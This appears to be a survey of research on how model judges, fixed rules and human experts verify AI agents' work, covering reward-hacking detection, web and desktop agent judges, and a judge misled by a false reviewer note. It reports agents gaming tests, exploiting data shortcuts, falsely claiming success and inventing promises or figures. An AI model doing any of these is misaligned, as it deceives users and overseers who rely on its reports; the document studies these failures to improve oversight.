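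Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 look for cheating in the transcripts. The judges caught 86% to 89% of it on tasks from LiveCodeBench. On tasks from SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. The LiveCodeBench result suggests that the judges in EvilGenie, which also uses that benchmark, may have missed some cases too, though the judges and the types of cheating were different. The lower rates on SWE-bench suggest that cheating is much harder to spot in a large project than in a single short program.

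One SWE-bench task was to stop Django's MySQL code from relying on two outdated setting names. The altered test required an old name to take priority over its replacement when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as "backward compatibility". Claude Opus 4, as the judge, accepted the explanation.

These labels are cleaner than EvilGenie's, though Gabor and colleagues object that some of the behaviour isn't so bad. An agent that corrects a wrong test has broken its instructions, but many users would welcome the correction.

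Newer judges do better on the easier tasks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the judge, caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Fixed rules, which looked for things like edited test files and test values copied into the solution, caught 27 of the 55 cheats and also flagged 5 honest runs. The rules missed special-case code that didn't copy a test value, such as returning 0 whenever one of the inputs was 0.

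All 55 cheats were of one fairly obvious kind, in which the agent adapted its code to fit the altered test. The judge was also from the same model family as the agents. The result shows that a current model can recognise simple special cases in short programs, but not whether the 42% to 65% figure on SWE-bench tasks has improved.

### BAITBENCH: giving the judge the held-out scores

A judge can also use held-out results as evidence. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build models that predict a value from a table of data. The agents tried to improve their score on a public test set that contained a shortcut. A hidden test set lacked the shortcut, so any gain from using it would disappear there.

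In one of the three tasks, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device. The value to predict is

y = βᵀx + b + noise

where βᵀx is the part that an honest model can learn from the row's features x, and b is a fixed offset for that entity, unrelated to the features. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test set. A program can therefore average an entity's values in the training data and use that average as its prediction, which captures the offset too. The hidden set contains only new entities, so this lookup fails. The second task has near-copies of the public test rows in the training data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can do better than 50% except by luck.

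Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged 1,258 runs and, on average, labeled 57.1% of them reward hacking. They agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. On the coin-flip task, agreement fell to 86.4% and kappa to 0.52. GPT-5.4 labeled 21.0% of those runs reward hacking and Claude labeled 11.7%, because they applied different standards for how far above 50% a score could get by chance.

The judges had a lot of help. Their prompt named the shortcut in each task, and they also received the agent's code, its trajectory and its scores on both test sets, which the researchers had recomputed. They were instructed to report reward hacking if the code contained an exploit or if the solution showed the expected drop in performance on the hidden set, so they could decide many cases just by comparing the two scores.

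The judges' verdicts matched the scores. On the two tasks with a learnable pattern, the median increase in prediction error on the hidden set was 1.005 for runs labelled as reward hacking and 0.012 for the others. But the judges had seen those scores, so Prasad and colleagues call this "a coherence check rather than independent validation". With a gap that large, a short program that compared the scores would probably have given most of the same verdicts.

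The judges' high agreement doesn't show that they were right, because they read the same evidence under the same instructions. The researchers collected 31 human labels, deliberately choosing mostly difficult runs. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases, not counting unclear ones. The two judges agreed with each other in 23 labelled cases, but the human disagreed with both in 5 of those. This shows that two judges can make the same mistake, though their error rate over all runs is probably lower than in this difficult sample.

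Reading the run mattered most on the coin-flip task. Both judges found reward hacking in 41 of its runs, and in every one the evidence was in the trajectory and not directly visible in the submitted code. An agent can try many models against the public labels, keep the one that happens to score best, and submit a program that looks ordinary. A judge that saw only the final file, as in EvilGenie, would have had little chance of catching this.

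## Web agents scored by experts, by fixed rules and by models: AgentRewardBench

Coding benchmarks can reuse the tests that developers wrote for their own projects. Web tasks such as buying cereal or looking up a travel time have no such tests, so benchmark makers write a separate rule for each task or ask a model for a verdict. Lù and colleagues compared both methods with human experts' verdicts on the same runs.

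AgentRewardBench uses 351 tasks from five benchmarks. WebArena and VisualWebArena use imitation shops, forums and similar sites, and many VisualWebArena tasks depend on pictures. AssistantBench contains questions that an agent has to answer from the live web. WorkArena and its harder successor WorkArena++ use ServiceNow, a platform for office work such as IT support. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3, which was not tested on VisualWebArena because it can't process images. This produced 1,302 trajectories, of which 196 were for development and 1,106 for the comparison.

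The 89.3% agreement between the six experts comes only from GPT-4o's runs on WebArena, the only runs that a second expert labelled. Agreement on the other benchmarks could be higher or lower.

Of the twelve judges, three followed earlier designs, including the one by Pan and colleagues. The other nine used a simpler prompt with various models. This prompt included the goal, the agent's actions and reasoning at each step, and the last page the agent reached. The page was provided either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a text outline of its headings, buttons and links.

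### Rules that reject good answers and judges that accept bad ones

The most precise model judge, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The benchmarks' own rules had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%.

The counts here are calculated from the published percentages. According to the experts, 295 of the 1,106 runs succeeded. The judge passed 245 of the successful runs and 106 of the failed ones, while the rules passed 165 and 32. The judge therefore made 156 errors, mostly by passing failed runs, and the rules made 162, mostly by rejecting successful ones, so they were about equally accurate.

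A fixed rule can fail a correct answer because of its wording. One WebArena question asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The rule accepts only "Acadia National Park" with nothing added, so it marked the run as a failure.

This fault is fairly easy to fix. *TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, kept fixed rules but converted answers to a standard form before comparing them. The rules then agreed with a model judge 99.87% of the time. However, *TimeWarp* uses tasks chosen to have little ambiguity, so this figure is unlikely to hold for open-ended requests.

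The accuracy of the rules also varied widely between benchmarks. On WorkArena's basic tasks, they passed 34 of 37 successful runs and no failed ones, a better record than any judge's. On AssistantBench, which scores an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer, they passed only one of eight successful runs, along with three failed ones.

A shopping task illustrates the judge's typical mistake. The user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right one, Cocoa Puffs, put it in the cart and stopped. The judge passed the run, writing that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal. A program that checked the shop's records for an order would have found none.

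### The effect on success rates and rankings

These errors matter most when someone uses the scores to choose an agent. The table gives each agent's success rate according to the experts, the GPT-4o judge and the rules.

| Agent | WebArena: experts | judge | rules | VisualWebArena: experts | judge | rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% | 28.3% | 34.8% | 23.9% |
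| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% | 35.9% | 47.8% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% | 21.7% | 34.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% | – | – | – |

On WebArena, the rules shrink Claude's lead over Qwen from 21.8 points to 1.3. They also put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o, which Lù and colleagues cite as a serious weakness of rule-based scoring. But their judge also puts Qwen ahead of GPT-4o, because it raises Qwen's score by 19 points and GPT-4o's by only 8. On VisualWebArena, the judge correctly puts GPT-4o first, whereas the rules put Claude first.

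The changes in ranking depend on few tasks. Each of these agents attempted 78 WebArena tasks in the comparison, so the judge put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o by only two runs, while the experts put GPT-4o ahead by seven, or 9 points. The judge was also more lenient towards Qwen than towards GPT-4o, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Li shows that if a judge is better than chance and makes errors at the same rates for two agents, it will shrink the difference between them but keep their order. The order can change only if the judge's error rates differ between the agents, or if its errors happen to favor one agent in a small sample.

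### Why the judges believed the agents

Lù and colleagues read through the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and describe four common kinds, without giving their frequencies.

Sometimes the agent misreads the page and the judge accepts the mistake. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column. Qwen opened the second item in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that this was the item the user wanted. The judge had no screenshot and accepted Qwen's claim.

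In other cases the agent claims to have done something it didn't do. A WorkArena++ task required a search filter with a particular ID. After several failed attempts, the agent declared success with no filter in place, and the judge repeated the claim as fact.

The cereal case is an example of a missed detail in the instructions. Here the agent said only that it had found the product, and the judge assumed that the agent had also bought it.

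In the last kind of error, the judge misinterprets an action. A user wanted the shortest driving time from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to Schenley Park. Qwen found the time but then used the action that reports a task as impossible, so the user got no answer. The judge passed the run because the time was on the screen.

In the first two cases the judge treated the agent's account as evidence of what had happened. An experiment with a smaller judge, GPT-4o mini, suggests that this was common. Lù and colleagues varied what it saw of the final page:

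| What the judge saw of the final page | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | 62.1% | 81.7% | 70.6% |
| Accessibility tree only | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7% |
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 66.7% |

When the judge saw only the agent's actions and reasoning, not the page, its precision was less than four points below the best result. Seeing the page helped it recognise more successes but hardly helped it catch false claims.

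Giving the judge both the screenshot and the tree was no better than giving it one. Lù and colleagues think the extra material distracted the judge. The differences are small, so chance could explain some of them, and the comparison used only one, fairly weak model. A simpler reason not to expect much from the combination is that the screenshot and the tree describe the same final page. If the agent chose the wrong item from a grid five steps earlier, neither shows that grid.

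A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) retested the task about the second row and second column, in which Claude had opened the right product and Qwen the wrong one, with a much newer judge, Astra. Astra passed both runs when asked which had probably succeeded, but neither when asked whether the record supported success. The researchers then added saved layout information that linked each grid position to its product and the page it led to. With this information, Astra passed Claude and failed Qwen under both questions. Earlier screenshots alone had not been enough, because the requested position was off the screen. The judge needed the fact that decided the task, which a longer record didn't necessarily contain.

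The judges were especially bad at identifying side effects, one of the supposed advantages of reading a transcript. The experts found unnecessary and potentially harmful actions in 72 of the 1,106 runs. GPT-4o flagged 66 of these, but it raised about 860 flags, so more than nine in ten were false alarms. The Claude judges raised fewer flags, but only about one in seven was correct. The judges were much better at recognising when an agent was stuck in a loop, which is visible from the list of actions.

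### WebJudge's answer

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tried to give the judge the right evidence from the whole run. Their judge, WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, such as a required location or price range.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to these points from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score 3 or more.
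3. The judge reads the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, and decides between success and failure.

This avoids two problems with earlier judges. Those given only the last screenshot missed anything that happened before it, and those given every screenshot could receive more than a hundred from one run. WebJudge also leaves out the agent's final reply, because Xue and colleagues found that replies often contained invented claims. In one case, a user wanted cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, and the agent listed cars in Wisconsin and California as nearby.

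WebJudge was first tested on Online-Mind2Web, its developers' own set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. With o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, WebJudge agreed with human labels 85.7% of the time. The success rates it gave six agents differed from those based on human labels by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

They then applied WebJudge to AgentRewardBench. With GPT-4o as its model, the success rates WebJudge reported differed from the experts' by an average of 5.9 percentage points, compared with 8.1 for the GPT-4o judge that Lù and colleagues had used and 9.8 for the rules. These averages cover WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena++. With o4-mini, WebJudge reached the highest precision of any judge so far, 82.0%, but its average gap grew to 10.5 points, larger than that of the rules.

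The counts in this table, again calculated from the published percentages, explain how both results can be true.

| Checker | Successful runs passed (of 295) | Failed runs passed (of 811) | Precision | Recall | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 165 | 32 | 83.8% | 55.9% | 162 |
| Earlier GPT-4o judge | 245 | 106 | 69.8% | 83.1% | 156 |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 210 | 75 | 73.7% | 71.2% | 160 |
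| WebJudge with o4-mini | 141 | 31 | 82.0% | 47.8% | 185 |

WebJudge with GPT-4o made about as many errors as the earlier judge, but the success rates it gave agents were closer to the experts' because its false passes and false fails nearly cancelled out. That helps when estimating an agent's average score, but not when identifying which runs succeeded. WebJudge with o4-mini had about as few false passes as the fixed rules, but it rejected more than half of the successful runs, somewhat more than the rules did.

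WebJudge's improvement therefore came mostly from greater strictness, which its instructions encourage. For example, the judge must fail a run if the agent sets a price filter any broader or narrower than the range the user asked for. Such rules catch real mistakes, such as searching for cars from 2001 to 2012 when the user wanted 2004 to 2012, but they may also reject an agent that found the right item without using the filter properly.

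The method has a practical advantage over fixed rules because nobody has to write a check for each task or repair it when a website changes. Xue and colleagues also trained a small model to choose the screenshots, which cut calls to a large model to two per run. On AgentRewardBench, this version had a precision of 75.7% and an average gap of 6.0 points.

### Where precision stands in 2026

Recent judges have well over 70% precision on AgentRewardBench, but lower recall than earlier ones. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus as judges. Those that write out a verdict had precision of 77% to 89% and recall of 35% to 65%. Even a judge with both the highest precision and the highest recall in those ranges would have an F1 of 0.75, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.76 in 2025.

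The comparison is loose, because *To Jev or Not to Jev* shortened the agent's reasoning to 400 characters per step and apparently used a smaller sample, probably with only 75 successful runs. The paper also contains evidence that strictness is partly a matter of choice. It mainly studies decision models, which give each run a score and let the user set the threshold for a pass. At the standard threshold of 0.5, Kev-4B had a precision of 65.3% and a recall of 88.0%, while Jev 1.14 had 87.5% and 53.3%. A third model, pplx-decider 1.2, fell between them, at 77.4% and 70.7%. Pplx-decider was about as good as GPT-5.6 and Opus at giving successful runs higher scores than failed ones. The decision models still detected side effects poorly, with F1 scores between 6.5% and 35.3%.

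The wording of the question also affects how strictly a model judges. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Astra judged 300 tasks that both Qwen and Claude had attempted for AgentRewardBench. Asked to predict whether each run had succeeded, it gave Claude a success rate of 26.7% and Qwen 18.3%, below the experts' 33.0% and 22.3%. Asked whether the record supported success, it gave them 14.5% and 13.2%, and Claude's lead fell from 8.3 points to 1.3. The lead is 10.7 points by the experts' labels and 0.7 by the rules. A strict judge can therefore hide a real difference between agents, much as the rules do, because it counts a successful run that leaves little evidence as a failure.

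#### The Universal Verifier

Microsoft researchers claim to reduce false passes without this drawback. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a judge called the Universal Verifier. It writes a rubric from the task before it sees the run, then rates every screenshot against every rubric item so that each item gets its own evidence. It scores the rubric once from the agent's actions and text, and again with the screenshots. If the agent's claims conflict with the screenshots, it relies on the screenshots. A separate step checks for side effects, and a final step decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Judging one typical run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

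This catches small made-up details that a human reader could easily miss. For example, one agent had to report the performance of an image-captioning model. It opened the right paper, whose abstract gives an improvement of 2.8%, but reported 6.2%.

The rubrics took a lot of work. Early versions included requirements that the user never stated, which Rosset and colleagues call phantom criteria. For a task to find a concert and songs by its performers, the early rubric required ticket prices and links to the songs, so a run failed that later passed under the revised rubric. The Google engineers who corrected Gemini's rubrics for code removed similar requirements.

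The researchers compared their verifier with WebJudge on 140 runs labelled in-house and 106 Online-Mind2Web runs labelled by annotators hired through the company Browserbase.

| Judge | In-house: bad runs passed | Good runs failed | Browserbase: bad runs passed | Good runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
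| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

A newer model made WebJudge stricter but not much better, the same pattern as on AgentRewardBench. When both used the same model, the Universal Verifier had far fewer false passes than WebJudge, and on the in-house runs it also had fewer false fails. This is good evidence that how a judge gathers information matters, as well as which model it uses.

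However, these figures probably make the verifier look better than it is. The lead researcher developed it over 32 rounds by measuring it on the in-house runs, so its 1% there doesn't show how it does on new data. On the Browserbase set, the annotators gave their final labels after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed 34 of their judgments, 31 of them from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. Against the labels they gave before seeing its output, the verifier marked 62% of the successful runs as failures and had a kappa of 0.39. The two annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57, so the claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other depends on the later labels.

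The annotators may well have been right to change their minds. One had approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent had set all the filters correctly, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the results. People can also defer to a confident explanation, though, and nobody checked the changed labels independently. The same doubt applies to *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), where experts "double-check" WebJudge's verdicts on 500 runs and agree with 90% of them. *StructAgent* (2026) reports that a WebJudge-style judge agreed with human labels on 86% of 150 runs, with 7 false passes and 14 false fails.

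When most runs fail, a judge can have fairly poor precision even if it passes few of the failed ones. Fewer than one in five of the Browserbase runs succeeded, so the 8% of failed runs that the Universal Verifier passed were numerous compared with the successful runs. Its published scores imply a precision of a little over 60% on these runs, compared with about 30% for WebJudge with o4-mini. Precision figures from different sets of runs are therefore hard to compare unless the agents succeeded about equally often.

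#### Desktops, phones and blocked websites

Results on other kinds of software are similarly uneven. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested an image-based judge and found precision of 79% on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), 68% on desktop tasks (OSWorld) and 43% on scientific software (ScienceBoard). A system that had a model write checking programs was slightly less precise on phones, slightly more precise on desktops, and more precise on scientific software, at 51%. The paper's own system, also called VeriCUA, explores the application before writing its checks. It reached 91% precision and 88% recall on phones, and 80% precision and 71% recall on desktops. It gave no verdict in about a fifth of cases, which counted as fails.

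Live websites sometimes block the agent, and the evaluator must then decide how to score the run. Imitation sites mostly avoid this problem. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which describes a system for training web agents, examined 100 failed runs and attributed 51 to access or environment problems and another 9 to badly defined tasks or the judge. Rosset and colleagues give blocked runs two scores. An agent that meets a login page it can't pass, and reports this honestly, gets full marks for its work but fails on the outcome. A single pass-or-fail verdict can't distinguish that agent from one that gave up or made a mistake.

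#### Doubts about the experts' labels

Recall on AgentRewardBench may be low partly because the experts passed some runs that had failed. Rosset and colleagues had one of their own annotators review 30 runs that the experts had called successful, and the annotator rejected 8. In one of these, the user wanted the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened an item with a phone screenshot. Because the sample was only 30 runs, the true share that the annotator would reject could be from about 14% to 44%. The review also relied on a single annotator, who applied Microsoft's guidelines, which differ from the experts'.

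If the sample is typical, a judge that applied Microsoft's standard perfectly would have a recall of about 73% on AgentRewardBench. The newest judges' recall is between 35% and 65%, so the difference in standards could explain only part of their strictness.

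## What the judge is shown: the final reply, every step or the live environment

AgentRewardBench gave its judges the agent's actions and reasoning and the last page the agent reached. Some judges get much less, perhaps only the agent's final reply to the user. Others get more, up to a working copy of the computer the agent used. Giving a judge more access takes more money and effort, and it doesn't always improve the verdict.

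### Faults planted at a refund desk

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured what a judge gains from seeing every step instead of only the final reply. The agent handles refund requests at a simulated support desk. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm that the order is eligible, and refund exactly the authorised amount. If the order isn't eligible, the agent must pass the case to a person. It must then reply to the customer, saying only what the records support.

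A script, not a model, played the agent and handled each case correctly. A program then changed one step and reran the case, so Mohammadi knew exactly which runs were faulty without relying on tests or human experts. The set contains 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault.

Mohammadi calls a fault silent if the case still ends with the correct refund or handover, and loud if it doesn't. These labels don't depend on whether the fault changes the reply. For example, refunding the full price when the agent should have deducted a restocking fee is a loud fault, but in this test the reply still quotes the correct, lower amount, so nobody could detect the fault by reading it.

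The outcome judge read only the customer's request and the final reply. The step judge read every thought, tool call and result, and was instructed to check each step. Both judges used Qwen2.5 14B, a small model from 2024 that runs on a single workstation. The rule engine was an ordinary program with eight rules, such as a ban on refunds before a successful eligibility check. The table shows how often each of the three flagged a run as faulty.

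| Kind of run | Right outcome? | Reply changed? | Rule engine | Outcome judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Asks for the policy on a product that doesn't exist | Yes | No | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | Half the time | No | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | No | 100% | 76% | 100% |
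| Stops before resolving the case | No | Yes | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | Yes | 0% | 50% | 18% |
| Clean run | Yes | – | 0% | 33% | 0% |

Overall, the step judge caught 86% of the faults and the outcome judge caught 61%. The rates were 77% and 45% for silent faults, and 98% and 84% for loud faults.

Even the 61% figure overstates how well the outcome judge detected faults. For the first four kinds of fault, the reply is identical to the one in the clean run that Mohammadi started from, so the judge gave the same verdict on both runs in all 151 pairs where it saw both. In those pairs, it flagged a faulty run only when it also flagged the clean one. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent handed over a case because the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. Wrong refunds occur mostly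 in the kinds of case it flagged anyway, so it seemed to catch about three quarters of them.

Mohammadi corrects for this with a simple subtraction:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

The outcome judge scores 0.16 and the step judge 0.83. On the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged, the outcome judge scores 0 and the step judge 1. Reporting silent and loud faults separately doesn't solve the problem, because the subtraction lowers the outcome judge's result from 0.84 to 0.39 on loud faults and from 0.45 to 0.05 on silent ones.

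The subtraction also helps identify judges that flag almost every run. Llama 3.1 8B, an even smaller model, flagged 397 of the 400 runs when told to check each step. Its F1 for finding faults was 0.85 because three quarters of the runs were faulty, but its paired discrimination was about zero.

### What the step judge missed

The step judge rarely checked the reply against the record. In one run, the agent told the customer, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the record mentions no subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run. It caught 9 of the 50 invented promises, and 8 of those 9 were the same sentence about a voucher. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its reasoning and accepted it. A separate check of the reply might help, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

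The judge's instructions mattered as well as what it was shown. When the same model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on faults that left the reply unchanged was 0.69 instead of 1. It scored about zero when it was told to check the steps but saw only the reply.

Mohammadi added a ninth rule to the rule engine that required the steps in a fixed sequence. It caught every case in which the agent looked up the order instead of reading the policy, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other eight rules had passed, mostly because the agent had handed over the same case more than once.

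Each verdict also came with a confidence score, from 0.5 for a guess to 1 for certainty. Mohammadi assessed these scores with expected calibration error, which sorts verdicts into ten groups by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and the share of its verdicts that were right. The error was 0.253 for the outcome judge and 0.033 for the step judge, or average gaps of about 25 and 3 percentage points.

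A judge can have a low error even if its confidence gives no warning of mistakes. The step judge was 92% confident when it passed the run with the invented subscription, about as confident as when it correctly passed clean runs. It was right 89% of the time, so a judge with the same accuracy that always claimed about 90% confidence would also have a low error. The error also depends on how many runs are faulty. The Llama judge flagged nearly everything with a confidence near 90%, and its error was 0.148 because 75% of the runs were faulty. If only 5% had been faulty, its error would have been about 0.85.

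The outcome judge would be almost useless if faults were rare. If 5% of runs were faulty, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. The step judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but 100 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, at which only 55% of its flags would be correct. Taking the majority of three step-judge verdicts tripled the cost without a measurable gain, mainly because all three usually missed the same faults.

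These results come from planted faults and small judges, and real failures may look different. Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B act as the agent in 60 cases. The rule engine and a check of the outcome found 13 failures. In all 13, the agent stopped too early, which changes the reply. In a later rerun on newer software, the judge shown only the reply caught 11 of the 13, while the step judge caught 6. The step judge still made fewer errors overall, 11 compared with 20, because it flagged far fewer good runs. Its advantage was much smaller than on the planted faults, two thirds of which were designed not to show in the reply.

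The rerun also showed that the outcome judge was unstable. With the same model and prompt, its detection rate on the reply-unchanged faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, although it had no more information about those faults than before.

### Hundreds of screenshots in one request

A clean run at the refund desk has six steps, but an agent on a desktop computer can take well over a hundred, each with its own screenshot. WebJudge handles long runs by keeping only the screenshots it rates as relevant. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave its judge every screenshot.

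The benchmark has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals in total, and the agent must complete each task's subgoals in order. In one task, the agent makes a spreadsheet with a bar chart, then a report that uses the figures, then a presentation that includes the chart. For each step of a run, the judge identifies which subgoal the agent was pursuing and decides whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. Human annotators labelled the same steps, spending 5 to 20 hours on each task.

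The first version of the judge used a separate request for every combination of step and subgoal. A run with 100 steps and 10 subgoals would need at least 1,000 requests, and none of them included the judge's answers about earlier steps. The second version handled the steps one at a time and gave the judge its earlier answers, which was slow. The final version puts the whole run into one request, including all the screenshots, actions and reasoning. These requests can reach 500 megabytes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle them. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about the size of the request, the number of images or the length of the input.

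With the most reasoning allowed, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the annotators 94.1% of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal. A second person agreed with them 95.6% of the time. Using Sol to judge the whole set cost about $250, or 82 cents a run. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, agreed with the annotators 91.2% of the time and cost about 5 cents a run.

Sol was much worse at recognising when a subgoal was impossible. Its macro-F1 for feasibility (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no") was 62%, compared with 92% for the second person. It called the subgoal infeasible in about 5% of steps, while the annotators did so in 15%. Part of the difficulty is that a screenshot doesn't show what is inside a closed menu, so a reader can't always tell whether the option the agent needs exists. But this can't fully explain the gap, because the annotators worked from the same recorded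 steps.

Wang and colleagues use this judge to rank agents by the share of tasks in which they completed every feasible subgoal. They report the judge's agreement with people on individual subgoals and on the percentage completed in each task, but not how often it gets this all-or-nothing verdict right. A typical task has about nine subgoals. If the judge is right about each one 94.1% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all nine right 58% of the time. Its errors probably cluster in a few difficult runs, and some don't change the overall verdict, so the real figure should be higher.

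### Giving the judge the agent's computer

A judge with tools can open the files or query the database itself, as the judge in the VoteNet case could. Shi and colleagues credit this idea to *Agent-as-a-Judge*, by Mingchen Zhuge and colleagues, which tested agent judges on software projects. *AJ-Bench* extends the test to 155 tasks in web research, files and databases, and office programs.

The agent has finished by the time the judge starts, so Shi and colleagues first rebuild the final state. They start a fresh copy of the environment and repeat the agent's recorded actions in order. The judge can then inspect the files, database or document as the agent left them. Each office run gets its own cloud machine so many judges can work at once. Replay works only if the same actions always lead to the same result, so the researchers removed office tasks with unpredictable pop-up windows. For web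 research, the judge opens live pages instead, and the researchers left out questions about things that change quickly, such as prices.

In one task, the agent had to collect every 2024 date from a folder of files into a timeline. The judge listed the folder's contents, opened the timeline, read some of the source files to confirm the dates and checked that the entries were in order.

Tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3, averaged over seven groups of tasks. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the 13 models without tools, scored 75.1, slightly below DeepSeek with tools and slightly above GPT-5 mini with tools.

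A useful baseline for these scores is a judge that passes every run, which gets an F1 of 67 when half of the runs are good. On *AJ-Bench*, the published error rates imply that between 45% and 50% of the work was good in six of the groups and about 66% in the other, so such a judge would average about 67 there too. Nine of the 13 models without tools scored lower than that, including Claude Opus 4.5 (66.8), GPT-5 (61.0) and GPT-5.1 (53.5).

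These judges did have some skill. Without tools, GPT-5 mini passed 33% of the good slide presentations and 14% of the bad ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent. Its F1 was only 45 because it rejected so many good ones. The error rates are more informative than F1 about what the tools changed:

| Task | GPT-5 mini: bad runs passed | GPT-5 mini: good runs failed | DeepSeek V3.2: bad runs passed | DeepSeek V3.2: good runs failed |
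|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web research | 40% → 18% | 37% → 41% | 44% → 41% | 30% → 17% |
| Deep web research | 39% → 37% | 38% → 28% | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% |
| Files | 42% → 38% | 34% → 25% | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| Databases | 46% → 35% | 26% → 29% | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
| Slides | 14% → 16% | 67% → 29% | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
| Text documents | 39% → 28% | 56% → 28% | 39% → 28% | 25% → 17% |
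| Spreadsheets | 37% → 9% | 35% → 25% | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

(The arrows run from no tools to tools. For web research, the rates refer to single items in the agent's answer.)

With tools, DeepSeek wrongly failed fewer good runs in every group, but it caught only slightly more of the bad ones. It still passed about half of the failed file runs and more than half of the failed database runs, even though it could inspect the files and query the databases.

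Shi and colleagues attribute only about 7% of DeepSeek's judging errors on file tasks to missing or badly chosen tool calls. In about 56% of these errors, DeepSeek misread what the tools returned. In about 37%, it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, as the judge did in the duplicate-files task.

More reasoning didn't reliably raise scores. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 with low reasoning effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high, while DeepSeek scored 77.3 without its thinking mode and 77.1 with it. Allowing more rounds of tool use raised scores, especially when the limit had been very low. In OSWorld-Pro, by contrast, extra reasoning made Sol much better at recognising completed subgoals, though somewhat worse at judging feasibility.

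Tools did not always help. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks fell from 69.8 without tools to 62.7 with them. When Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini with a different agent framework, its score on broad web research was 51.1 with tools and 60.8 without. Some groups are small (only 24 runs for text documents), and the reference labels for broad web research come from a vote among six language models.

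### When a note contradicts the evidence

A tool-using judge can find the right facts and still change its verdict because someone told it to expect a different one. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to the judge's instructions, claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. If the judge had passed the run without that sentence, they wrote that the expert had found some requirements unmet, and if it had failed the run, that the agent had met every requirement.

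Brown and colleagues tested judges on about 980 runs from *AJ-Bench*, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each judge ruled on each run three times without a note and three times with a note that contradicted its majority verdict. The judges always had tools to inspect the result. In practice, a judge might receive similar information from an earlier reviewer or a cheaper screening model.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy if notes contradict only correct verdicts | Accuracy if notes contradict all verdicts |
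|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% | 67.8% |
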